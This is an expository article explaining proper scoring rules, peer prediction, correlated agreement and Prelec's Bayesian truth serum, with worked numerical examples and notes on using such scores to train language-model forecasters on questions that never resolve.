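# Peer prediction, reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum: rewarding forecasts that no outcome will settle

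## Scoring a forecast when no outcome arrives

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding people for information that nobody can check. An organiser puts the same question to several people and gives each a reward, called a peer score, that depends on how her answer relates to the others' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) introduced the specific method called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, for product reviews and similar ratings. In the same year, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum for survey questions with no knowable true answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to forecasting with a method that pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' forecasts. Lehmann (2025) reviewed more than 25 such schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and found limited and generally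 weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

Anyone who rewards forecasts needs such methods when the outcome is far off. In 2022 the organisers of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions, how likely human extinction is by 2100. The median expert answered 6% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An organiser who wants careful answers has to pay for them now, about 75 years before anyone can check them. A developer who wants to train a language model on the same question also needs a score now.

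### Paying for accuracy

When an outcome does arrive, forecasters can be paid according to a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Let p be the probability she states, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score gives her a penalty of (p − y)². The logarithmic score gives her a penalty of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Both rules are also strictly proper, meaning that any other statement gives a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

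A line of algebra shows why it works. Suppose she believes the probability is q. Her expected Brier penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score is also lowest when p = q.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One example is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between p and y. The expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), so a forecaster who thinks the event less likely than not minimizes it by reporting 0. If she believes the probability is 0.2, she expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.2 and 0.2 for reporting 0.

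The two proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. If a forecaster states a probability of 0.001 and the event happens, the Brier penalty is just under its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is 6.9 and keeps growing as the stated probability shrinks. Under either rule she still does best by reporting honestly, assuming she cares only about her average winnings and not about risk.

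### From payment to training

Developers now train language models with these formulas, reversing the sign so that a higher number is better. In reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers to one question from the model, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two sampled answers gave probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the event did not happen. Their Brier rewards are −0.01 and −0.09, which average −0.05, so the update makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely. Training repeats this over thousands of questions. A person can read the payment rule, work out that honesty maximizes her expected payment, and state her true belief on the first question, but a model need not represent the rule at all. Training strengthens whatever tendencies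 happened to come before high rewards, whether or not the model reasoned about why they were rewarded.

The choice among strictly proper scoring rules can affect a model's forecasts even when outcomes are available. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model, GPT-OSS-120B, separately on five such rules. A perfectly rational forecaster would give identical answers under all five, but the trained models did not. On 965 held-out questions, the untrained model had an average Brier penalty of 0.186. Training on the Brier score reduced it to 0.165, while training on a rule that concentrates on forecasts near one half reduced it only to 0.173. Training on the logarithmic score also reduced it to 0.165, and the resulting probabilities were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often such events occurred. Most conditions had only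 one training run, so repeating them could change the finer rankings.

A small choice in the training algorithm can do more damage than the choice of scoring rule. A common version of the method subtracts the average from each group's rewards and then divides by their standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that this division can change the probability that training aims for, because rewards may be more spread out under one outcome than under another. For example, if the right answer is 0.2 and the model's sampled forecasts cluster tightly around it, Brier rewards vary about four times as much when the event happens as when it does not. The division then cuts the relative weight of cases where the event happens to about a quarter, and by the paper's formula this pulls the model towards a forecast of about 0.06. This can happen even though the scoring rule is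 proper, because the algorithm no longer maximises the score itself.

Developers sometimes depart from the pure rule on purpose. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared the Brier score alone with the Brier score plus a bonus for a correct answer, on questions where the model had to name an outcome and state its confidence. On hard questions, a model that states low confidence gains almost nothing on the Brier score from being right, so the score gives it little incentive to find the right answer. Adding the bonus raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score on the validation questions.

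All of this work depends on events that have already resolved. Turtel and colleagues used news questions that closed within 7 to 90 days. Ye and colleagues used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates between August 2025 and February 2026.

### What goes missing with the outcome

The extinction question has no y, so neither (p − y)² nor any reward based on it can be calculated. The organiser could promise to pay in 2100, but Miller and colleagues observed that an outcome can come too late to motivate anyone. Delayed payment also distorts forecasts of catastrophes. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an employee how likely their firm is to go bankrupt. She will be paid only if the firm survives, so the only penalty she faces is the one for y = 0, which is p² under the Brier score. Her best report is therefore zero, whatever she believes. An extinction forecaster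 who is to be paid in 2100 has the same incentive.

The organiser could instead pay everyone a flat fee. That removes the reason to lie, and with it the reason to do any research. (If there is some real chance of checking an answer, a proper score multiplied by that chance keeps its incentives, a possibility that matters later for questions that someone could check at a price.)

So the organiser scores each forecast using the other forecasters' answers. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is a forecaster's best policy whatever anyone else does. A peer score turns forecasting into a game, because each forecaster's best policy depends on what the others report. Lehmann therefore advises using proper scores whenever the truth is available.

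### Two forecasters and a rare event

To see how the game works, suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 before anyone looks into it. Each forecaster does her own research, which comes out either "worrying" or "reassuring". It comes out worrying with probability 0.8 if the event is going to happen and 0.3 if it isn't.

A forecaster's private signal is the result of her research, which the others have not directly seen. Her report is what she submits, which may not honestly reflect her signal. The example has a common prior, since everybody starts from the same 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 and people differ only in what their research found. It also has conditional independence, meaning that once we fix whether the event will happen, one forecaster's misleading result makes another's no more likely. Two forecasters who relied on the same mistaken article would break that assumption. Real panels can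 break the common prior too, and the gap between 6% and 1% may come from different starting points as well as different evidence.

A forecaster's research is worrying with overall probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. By Bayes' rule, a worried forecaster gives the event a probability of 0.08 / 0.35 = 0.229, and a reassured one gives it 0.02 / 0.65 = 0.031. Each can then calculate the probability that a peer is worried. It is 0.229 × 0.8 + 0.771 × 0.3 = 0.414 for the worried forecaster and 0.031 × 0.8 + 0.969 × 0.3 = 0.315 for the reassured one.

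| Private signal | How often it occurs | Belief that the event will happen | Chance that a peer is worried | Chance that a peer is reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 0.35 | 0.229 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| Reassuring | 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.315 | 0.685 |

The signals carry information about each other. Bad news raises a forecaster's estimate that her peer also has bad news from 0.35 to 0.414, which is still less than half. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that a person can take her own signal as evidence that others share it and still think she is in the minority.

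### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest peer score rewards two people when their answers match. The ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, used this rule to collect labels for over a hundred million images. Two players saw the same image and scored points when they typed the same word.

Paying forecasters to match a peer fails in the example. Suppose a forecaster gets a dollar if her report matches that of an honest peer. If her research was worrying, she expects 41.4 cents for saying so and 58.6 cents for saying "reassuring". If her research was reassuring, she does best by telling the truth, which earns her an expected 68.5 cents. So everyone says "reassuring", and the organiser loses the worried reports, the only ones that would have moved an estimate up from 0.1.

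According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), paying for agreement can sustain honest reports in a two-signal problem when a forecaster who sees either signal thinks a peer most likely saw the same one. With the example's 0.8 and 0.3, this condition holds when the starting probability is between 0.2 and 0.7. Below 0.2, the worried forecasters have reason to hide their news, which is awkward because people most want a peer score for questions about catastrophes, which are rare. The condition can also fail when neither outcome is rare. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have good experiences with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 0.54 probability of having a good one, so a reward for agreement would lead her to report a good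 experience too.

When players can give richer answers, the same pressure makes their reports vaguer. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) give the example of a player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the other player may not know the species. They proved that paying for agreement can reliably draw out what is common knowledge among the players, and that no scheme without verification can do better unless its designer assumes something about how the players' information is related. Any scheme that improves on paying for agreement therefore depends on assumptions such as the common prior and conditional independence, and is only as reliable as those assumptions.

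Game theorists call an outcome of such a scheme an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing her own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Three kinds of equilibrium matter here.

- In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each participant's best choice, given that the others are honest. Agreement pay has none in the example.
- In an uninformative equilibrium, everyone gives the same answer whatever she knows. If all the forecasters say "reassuring", every pair matches and everyone collects the full dollar, whereas honest pairs would match only 59% of the time.
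- In a relabelling equilibrium, everyone swaps the answers in the same way, saying "worrying" for reassuring research and the reverse, and earns what honesty earns.

Uninformative equilibria are close to unavoidable in any scheme without verification, according to Waggoner and Chen, so a designer can realistically aim only to keep their rewards low. Relabelling, in which everyone consistently swaps the labels, is harder to penalise. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved that a truthful scheme whose designer does not know the prior cannot always reward honesty strictly more than such a swap. A little outside knowledge helps, since an organiser who knew that worrying research was the rarer kind would notice if 65% of reports were "worrying".

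The payments in the next two sections fix the failure of plain agreement by rewarding an answer for what it implies about other people's answers. They make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no one who reasons correctly and expects the others to be honest can expect to gain by lying. A model in training starts out doing neither. Rewarded for agreement, it would drift to "reassuring" without calculating anything, because that answer matched more often, and each peer that switched would strengthen the drift. Once half of the worried peers had switched, an honest "worrying" would match only 21% of the time.

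Better payments weaken that pull, but they do not guarantee where learners end up. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two participants who adjust their behaviour from round to round. They proved that the two can settle on a sequence of answers that ignores their signals altogether, even when both learn well enough that no fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more in hindsight. They also studied a narrower class of learners, which respond only to the rewards each strategy has accumulated and come to favour the strategy with the highest total strongly enough. For these, they proved that one of the repaired payments leads both learners to honesty or both to the consistent swap. This proof covers two learners with two possible signals, a much simpler setting than the training of a language model.

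## The peer-prediction method and the problem of agreed answers

The method Miller and colleagues published in 2005 still scores a forecaster against a peer, but it doesn't reward a match. The organiser uses the forecaster's report to work out a probability for what the peer will say, then scores that probability once the peer has reported. The peer's report takes the place of the missing outcome, so the organiser can use an ordinary proper scoring rule.

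### From a report to a prediction

To use the method, the organiser has to know the prior, which in the running example means the three numbers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3.

1. The organiser works out the chance that a peer is worried, which is 0.414 after a worrying signal and 0.315 after a reassuring one.
2. Each forecaster reports one word, "worrying" or "reassuring", without seeing the other reports.
3. The organiser picks another forecaster as her reference.
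4. The organiser looks up the prediction that her word implies and pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the reference actually said.

| Her report | Pay if the reference says "worrying" | Pay if the reference says "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|
| "Worrying" | ln 0.414 = −0.881 | ln 0.586 = −0.535 |
| "Reassuring" | ln 0.315 = −1.154 | ln 0.685 = −0.379 |

All the payments are negative, but the organiser can add the same constant to each without changing anyone's incentives.

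Suppose a forecaster's research was worrying and her reference is honest. If she says "worrying", her expected score is 0.414 × (−0.881) + 0.586 × (−0.535) = −0.678. If she says "reassuring", it is 0.414 × (−1.154) + 0.586 × (−0.379) = −0.700. She therefore expects to score about 0.02 higher by being honest, even though she still thinks her peer is probably reassured. A reassured forecaster also expects a higher score from telling the truth, −0.623 against −0.644. This is because the logarithmic score is proper, so a forecaster expects the best score when the organiser uses the probability she believes, and the organiser does so only if she reports honestly. She doesn't need to do the arithmetic as long as she trusts the organiser to do it correctly.

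A margin of 0.02 is small, but the organiser can widen it by multiplying every payment. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier also makes the research worthwhile. In the example the multiplier has to be very large. A forecaster who does no research does best to say "reassuring", which gives her an expected score of −0.650. If she does the research and reports honestly, she averages −0.643. If the research costs $50, each point of score has to be worth more than $6,600.

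The margin also depends on the organiser having the right prior. With the payments above, a forecaster gains by saying "worrying" only if she puts the chance of a worried peer above 0.364. Someone who started from a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1 stays just below that threshold even after worrying research, so she expects to earn more by hiding it. If forecasters' starting probabilities differed as much as the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%, some would expect to earn less by answering honestly.

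Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, or asking raters to state their own prior before they see the product. The first option suits a restaurant site with thousands of past ratings, but not forecasts of human extinction, which has no past cases. They also describe a harder case, in which an economist on a grant panel knows what computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion, she can sometimes gain by reporting one closer to theirs.

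### What an agreed answer pays

Honesty is not the only equilibrium of this method. If everybody says "reassuring" whatever their research found, each receives −0.379, compared with an average of −0.643 for honesty. Nobody gains by deviating, since a lone "worrying" would receive −0.535. The method calculates payments as if every "reassuring" came from an honest forecaster, so it rewards the group for predicting one another well even though there was nothing to predict. Everybody saying "worrying" is also an equilibrium, but it pays less than honesty, at −0.881. Kong and colleagues note that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium.

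The agreed answer can become the better choice well before everyone gives it. Once about one in eight of the worried forecasters hides her result, the chance that a worried forecaster's peer says "worrying" drops below 0.364, and the remaining worried forecasters do better to hide theirs too. Raising the payment per point increases the gain from collusion in the same proportion as the gain from honesty. At $6,600 a point, agreeing on "reassuring" would earn each forecaster about $1,740 more than honest work, and she could skip the research.

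Miller and colleagues proposed some defences against collusion. The organiser can choose each reference at random after the reports are in, or watch for suspicious patterns and call in an outside expert. The organiser can also make each forecaster fund another's payment, so that the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. But an honest group then gains nothing as a whole either, so the payments can't cover the cost of its research. Random matching makes it harder to plan with a particular partner, but it helps little when the safe answer is obvious to everyone.

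### The trick-or-treat experiment

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people actually find these agreed answers. They describe the study as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism. They used a generalised version of the method by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, which includes the 2005 original as a special case. The experiment had 861 games, played by 1,988 workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

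The players played children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round the group visited one of two kinds of house, chosen with equal probability. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid according to the group's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet. The same players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of earlier claims, but they could not talk. Each earned a dollar plus their average reward per round.

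| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Where the games ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, scored against one peer | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on all M&M's, 5% at most on honesty |
| 3 players, same pay for either match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on all gummy bears, under 4% on honesty |
| 4 players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, none on honesty |
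| 4 players, unanimity an equilibrium but badly paid | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on all M&M's, none on honesty |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. When the two agreed answers paid the same, players still coordinated. They settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of sweets), and some said afterwards that they had chosen them for that reason.

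Under the two four-player rules, unanimous answers were no longer attractive and mostly disappeared, but honest answers did not replace them. Between 16% and 20% of players told the truth throughout, and no game converged on all players telling the truth. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to answering at random. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been exploring because the payment table was too complex for them to settle on a strategy.

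In a fifth condition, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them reported truthfully in every round. The incentive scheme therefore seems to have made people less honest than a flat payment did. But the flat-pay players also had no group to watch or coordinate with, so the payment scheme may not explain the whole difference. More importantly, a player only had to look at her sweet to know the truth, whereas a forecaster has to do research, which a flat fee would not reward. Gao and colleagues say that peer prediction may suit tasks where honest work takes much more effort than gaming the scheme. Playing with the same partners for 20 rounds also made agreement easier to reach than it would be among strangers answering once.

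Other tests have gone better for peer prediction. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, compared it with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that it could perform similarly. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, mention another 2014 study in which uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem, but they point out that its participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder to converge on one. They still consider the trick-or-treat result compelling evidence that the choice between equilibria matters in practice.

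### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

An organiser who asks only one question cannot tell whether two people agree because they saw the same thing or because both always give the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this for yes-or-no tasks by using several questions. Their method rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts the agreement expected between answers to different questions.

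Three questions are enough to compute one payment. Two forecasters both answer question A. She also answers B, and her peer answers C. She gains 1 if their answers to A match, and loses 1 if her answer to B matches the peer's answer to C. Neither of them knows in advance which questions will serve which purpose. Her expected reward is therefore

P(match on the same question) − P(match on different questions).

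In the running example, two honest forecasters are both worried with probability 0.145 and both reassured with probability 0.445, so their answers to the same question match with probability 0.590. Their answers to unrelated questions match by chance with probability 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Their average reward is the difference, 0.045. Two people who always say "reassuring" match every time, on the same question and on unrelated ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If only one does this and the other is honest, they match 65% of the time in both comparisons, and the average reward is again zero.

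A forecaster's expected score for answering "worrying" is the chance that her peer gave the same answer about the same question, minus the chance that her peer gives that answer about any question, which is 0.35. This subtraction removes the disadvantage of giving the rarer answer. If her research was worrying, her expected score is 0.414 − 0.35 = 0.064 for "worrying" and 0.586 − 0.65 = −0.064 for "reassuring".

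The incentive to be honest also holds when some peers lie. If half of the worried peers say "reassuring", both 0.414 and 0.35 fall by half, so an honest "worrying" earns 0.032, less than before but still more than the lie. The 2005 payments would have stopped favoring honesty at a much lower rate of lying.

| What both forecasters do | Pay for agreement | 2005 method | Agreement minus chance agreement |
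|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.590 | −0.643 | 0.045 |
| Always say "reassuring" | 1 | −0.379 | 0 |
| Always say "worrying" | 1 | −0.881 | 0 |
| Swap the two words | 0.590 | −0.793 | 0.045 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh were mainly concerned with effort. In their model, a worwho makes no effort is right half the time, and one who tries does better. They proved that full effort followed by an honest report is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They also proved that this is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has a positive probability, however small, of including a trusted person who reports truthfully and is right more than half the time. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted people are.

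These results describe averages, and a single payment is very noisy. Each payment is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.70 around a mean of 0.045 for an honest forecaster. If the organiser scores each shared question with fresh comparison questions, an honest forecaster needs nearly a thousand scored questions before her average is likely to be clearly above zero. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from online courses, and connect this variability to fairness and to how participants learn.

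### More than two answers

Subtracting chance agreement can reward misreporting when there are more than two answers and some resemble each other. If two people grade essays from 1 to 5, a grader who would give a 1 has reason to expect her peer to be more likely than usual to give a 1 or a 2. Both graders can then raise their pay by reporting every 2 as a 1. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition that rules out this problem held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five. Probability forecasts have the same structure, since a forecaster who thinks 5% will expect more of her peers than usual to answer 10%.

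Their solution is called correlated agreement. For each pair of answers i and j, the organiser calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same question) − P(i) × P(j),

and counts the two answers as a match whenever Δ is positive. A 1 and a 2 then match, so nobody needs to turn one into the other. In the running example Δ is 0.0225 when both answers are the same and −0.0225 when they differ, so the rule reduces to the one for two answers. Each row of Δ adds up to zero, which is why a constant answer still earns nothing.

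Under correlated agreement, no combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the signals scores lower. But precise answers may not score higher than less precise ones. If "monkey" and "ape" correlate positively with exactly the same peer answers, the rule scores them identically, so a person who says "ape" for both loses nothing. About half of the course questions had answers that were interchangeable in this way.

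The organiser only needs to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, and can estimate that from the reports if there are enough questions. The number of questions that Shnayder and colleagues' proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so moving from two possible answers to ten multiplies it by about 125.

### Why processing a signal cannot help

Kong and Schoenebeck found a common principle behind these schemes, which is to pay each forecaster for the mutual information between her report and her peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In Claude Shannon's original version, it is the sum over all pairs of answers of

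P(a, b) × ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

It is zero when the two reports are unrelated, as they are when either person always says the same thing.

A forecaster can't increase this quantity by distorting her signal. She receives a signal X and submits a report R, and her peer reports Y. She may lie, round off or toss a coin, but R is related to Y only through X, so it adds no information about Y once X is known. X and R together therefore carry exactly as much information about Y as X alone. They also carry at least as much as R alone, so R can't carry more information about Y than X does. An honest report achieves the maximum because it preserves X completely.

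In the example, honest reports share about 0.0048 units of information. If one forecaster says "reassuring" half the time when she is worried, the figure falls to 0.0019. When everyone is honest, the 2005 method gives an average score of −0.643, compared with −0.647 for a prediction from base rates alone. Before rounding, the difference equals the 0.0048 units of information that honest reports share. But the method uses a fixed table built for honest reports, so it keeps rewarding forecasters for information even when their reports no longer contain any. The multi-question schemes measure the relationship in the reports themselves.

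The argument applies to any information two forecasters share, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by length. If length is quicker to judge and two graders agree on it more reliably than on quality, they can earn more by grading length. Two forecasters who read the same mistaken article can likewise share a lot of information.

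In practice, the organiser also has to estimate the mutual information from a limited number of answers. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of Shannon's version, because its formula is not a polynomial in the probabilities. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) replaced Shannon's version with a measure based on the determinant of the table of joint answers, which is a polynomial. The scheme needs only twice as many questions as there are possible answers. Researchers have since tried the score on panels of language models.

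When each question has two possible answers, four questions are enough. The organiser splits them into two pairs and scores each pair. The score is 1 if the forecasters agreed on both questions and their shared answer to one differed from their shared answer to the other, −1 if they disagreed on both in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two scores. In the example, a pair scores 0.045 on average when both forecasters are honest, so the payment averages 0.045², or about 0.002. If one forecaster hides half of her worrying results, each pair's average score halves and the average payment falls to a quarter.

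The advantage is a stronger guarantee, which *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines as "dominantly truthful". Honesty gives a forecaster the highest expected payment whatever the others do, and if she expects them to be honest, it pays strictly more than an uninformative answer. The 0.002 shows the weakness. In the example, more than 95% of payments are zero, so the scheme does little to reward effort unless the stakes are high. The 2026 paper reports that later work broadened the family of scores partly to improve these incentives.

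### Swapped answers and learning by trial

None of the multi-question schemes pays more for honesty than for a consistent swap, which also earns 0.045 under the two-answer rule. In the example, the 2005 method's payments would lead a forecaster to abandon the swap, because the organiser's prior already fixes which word should be the rarer one. The multi-question schemes don't use the prior, so they lack that protection.

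Shnayder and colleagues doubt that swapping would be a problem in practice, since people would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing by doing so. A forecaster who swaps alone under the two-answer rule loses 0.045 instead of gaining it. Their doubt is reasonable for people, who know what the words mean, but learners that adjust only to rewards have no reason to prefer honesty to swapping together.

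Feng and colleagues proved their result about such learners for a version of correlated agreement that runs over many rounds. In each round a learner gains 1 if its report matches its peer's current report and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report from the round before. The learner chooses among four strategies: reporting honestly, swapping, always saying "worrying" and always saying "reassuring". It favours those with the highest running totals.

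The proof depends on how those totals change. The strategy of always saying "worrying" gains 1 each time the peer says "worrying" and loses 1 in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The same is true of always saying "reassuring". Only honesty and swapping can build a lasting lead, and their totals always add up to zero, so when one rises the other falls. If one learner leans towards honesty while the other leans towards swapping, both tend to lose, and the leads of those strategies shrink. Eventually chance leads both learners to favour the same strategy, and their rewards then reinforce that choice in each other. Every learning rule that Feng and colleagues simulated also ended up at honesty or swapping, including one that the proof does not cover.

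The payment that defeats agreed answers in theory can therefore also defeat them when participants learn by trial and error. But the proof assumes that each possible agreement between the two learners is more likely than each possible disagreement. The rare-event example fails this condition, since two forecasters are both worried with probability 0.145, while the first is worried and the second reassured with probability 0.205. The learners also score all four strategies in every round, including those they did not use. A language model in training is rewarded only for the answers it produced, and it is not given a list of four strategies that includes honesty.

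### What the questions have to be like

All of these schemes assume a batch of questions that are alike before anyone looks into them, with signals drawn from the same probabilities. Most also assume that each participant uses the same strategy on every question. Shnayder and colleagues show that an organiser can justify the second assumption by giving each participant the questions in a random order, provided that participants can tell the questions apart only by their signals. Peer grading of hundreds of essays on one topic comes close to meeting this condition.

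Long-range forecasting questions differ in ways that forecasters can see without doing any research. Suppose half of a large batch concerns nuclear war and the other half asteroid impacts. Two forecasters could do no research and answer "worrying" to every nuclear question and "reassuring" to every asteroid question. They would match every time on the same question and half the time on different ones, so each would earn the difference, 0.5, which is about eleven times what honest research earns in the running example. They would not need to plan this together, because both can see each question's topic.

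Sorting the questions by topic would close that loophole but leave few questions in each group, and a forecaster may need to answer hundreds before her score means much. Sorting also wouldn't solve the deeper problem that subtracting chance agreement removes whatever all of a forecaster's answers have in common. Someone who carefully studies twenty possible catastrophes and concludes that each is unlikely gives the same answer twenty times and earns zero, as does someone who gives that answer without studying any of them. The scheme rewards forecasters for distinguishing between questions, but the organiser of an extinction forecast wants to know the overall level of risk.

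An organiser with only one question has nothing to subtract and again needs a prior. The Bayesian truth serum avoids that need by asking each forecaster to predict how the others will answer.

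## The Bayesian truth serum

In Prelec's scheme, each forecaster gives her own answer and predicts how the whole group's answers will divide. In the running example, an honest forecaster who is worried answers "worrying" and predicts that 41.4% of the group will do the same. An honest forecaster who is reassured answers "reassuring" and predicts that 31.5% of the group will answer "worrying".

The predictions replace the prior that the organiser needed in the 2005 method. The organiser could even calculate the prior from them. If worrying research turns up at an overall rate r, then r must equal r × 0.414 + (1 − r) × 0.315, which holds only when r = 0.35. But the organiser never needs to do this calculation, because the score uses the predictions directly.

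### Two scores

Let x be the share of the group that gave a particular answer, and let g be the geometric mean of the shares that the group predicted for it. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) Everyone who gave that answer receives the information score

ln(x / g).

The score is positive if the answer was more common than the group predicted, which Prelec calls "surprisingly common". If half the group gives an answer that the group predicted 25% would give, each person who gave it scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the group had predicted 75%, each would score −0.41.

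The second part of the payment, the prediction score, rewards accurate predictions. If a forecaster predicted a share y for each answer, she receives

α × Σ x ln(y / x),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. A perfect prediction scores zero and anything else scores less. This is the logarithmic rule again, with the group's answers in place of the outcome. It breaks down if someone predicts 0% for an answer that somebody gives, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, avoid this by mixing a small constant into every share.

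### Why an honest answer looks surprisingly common

A worried forecaster thinks 41.4% of the group will say "worrying", and she knows that the reassured members will predict only 31.5%. She expects the group's average prediction to be 0.414 × 41.4% + 0.586 × 31.5%, or 35.6%, which is below her own figure. So she expects "worrying" to be more common than the group predicts, even though she thinks it is the minority answer.

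A reassured forecaster reasons in the same way about her own answer. She expects 68.5% of the group to say "reassuring" and the average prediction of that share to be 65.3%. Each forecaster's research is evidence about everyone else's, and forecasters whose research came out differently lack that evidence.

Even perfectly rational forecasters would expect their own answers to be surprisingly common, and nobody in the example overestimates how many others share their view. Carvalho and Larson attribute the effect to that kind of overestimation, known as false consensus, but the effect can occur without it.

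### The example with a large group

In a very large group of honest forecasters, 80% say "worrying" if the event is going to happen and 30% if it isn't. Their predictions hardly differ between the two cases, because each forecaster knows only her own research.

| | The event will happen | The event will not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "worrying" | 80% | 30% |
| Geometric mean prediction for "worrying" | 39% | 34% |
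| Information score for "worrying" | +0.71 | −0.13 |
| Share saying "reassuring" | 20% | 70% |
| Geometric mean prediction for "reassuring" | 60% | 65% |
| Information score for "reassuring" | −1.11 | +0.07 |

A worried forecaster gives the event a probability of 0.229, so she expects a score of 0.229 × 0.71 − 0.771 × 0.13, or about +0.06, if she says "worrying" and −0.20 if she says "reassuring". A reassured forecaster expects +0.03 if she answers honestly and −0.11 if she lies.

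The incentive to do the research is also much stronger than under the 2005 method. Someone who does none expects an information score of about −0.05 whichever word she picks. With α set to 1, doing the research and reporting honestly raises her expected total by 0.095. If the research costs $50, each point has to be worth about $530 to cover it, compared with more than $6,600 under the 2005 method. The 2005 method needs more because it compares her with one peer, while the truth serum uses the answers of a large group, which show almost exactly whether the event is coming.

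If everybody agrees to say "reassuring" and predicts that everybody will, the actual and predicted shares are both 1, and both scores are zero. Honest forecasters average 0.043 on the information score. When α is 1, payments across the whole group always add up to zero, so honest forecasters average −0.043 on the prediction score and earn no more overall than a unanimous group. The organiser can fix this by choosing a smaller α. At one half, honest forecasters average about 0.02 in total, and unanimous ones still get nothing.

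### What Prelec proved

Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, a forecaster gets her highest expected score by giving her true answer and her true prediction, and that anything else gives her a strictly lower expected score. The theorem requires a group large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. Forecasters must have a common prior, although the organiser need not know it, and their signals must be drawn independently from the same distribution once the truth is fixed. Two forecasters must hold the same beliefs if and only if they have the same signal.

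The serum makes it unusually easy to check for a common prior, since two people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann found no study that reported this check, and notes that public data from similar surveys show people with very different priors. In the example, a forecaster who starts from 5% when everyone else starts from 10% should still report a worrying result, which she would have hidden under the 2005 payments. A forecaster who starts below about 4% does better to hide it.

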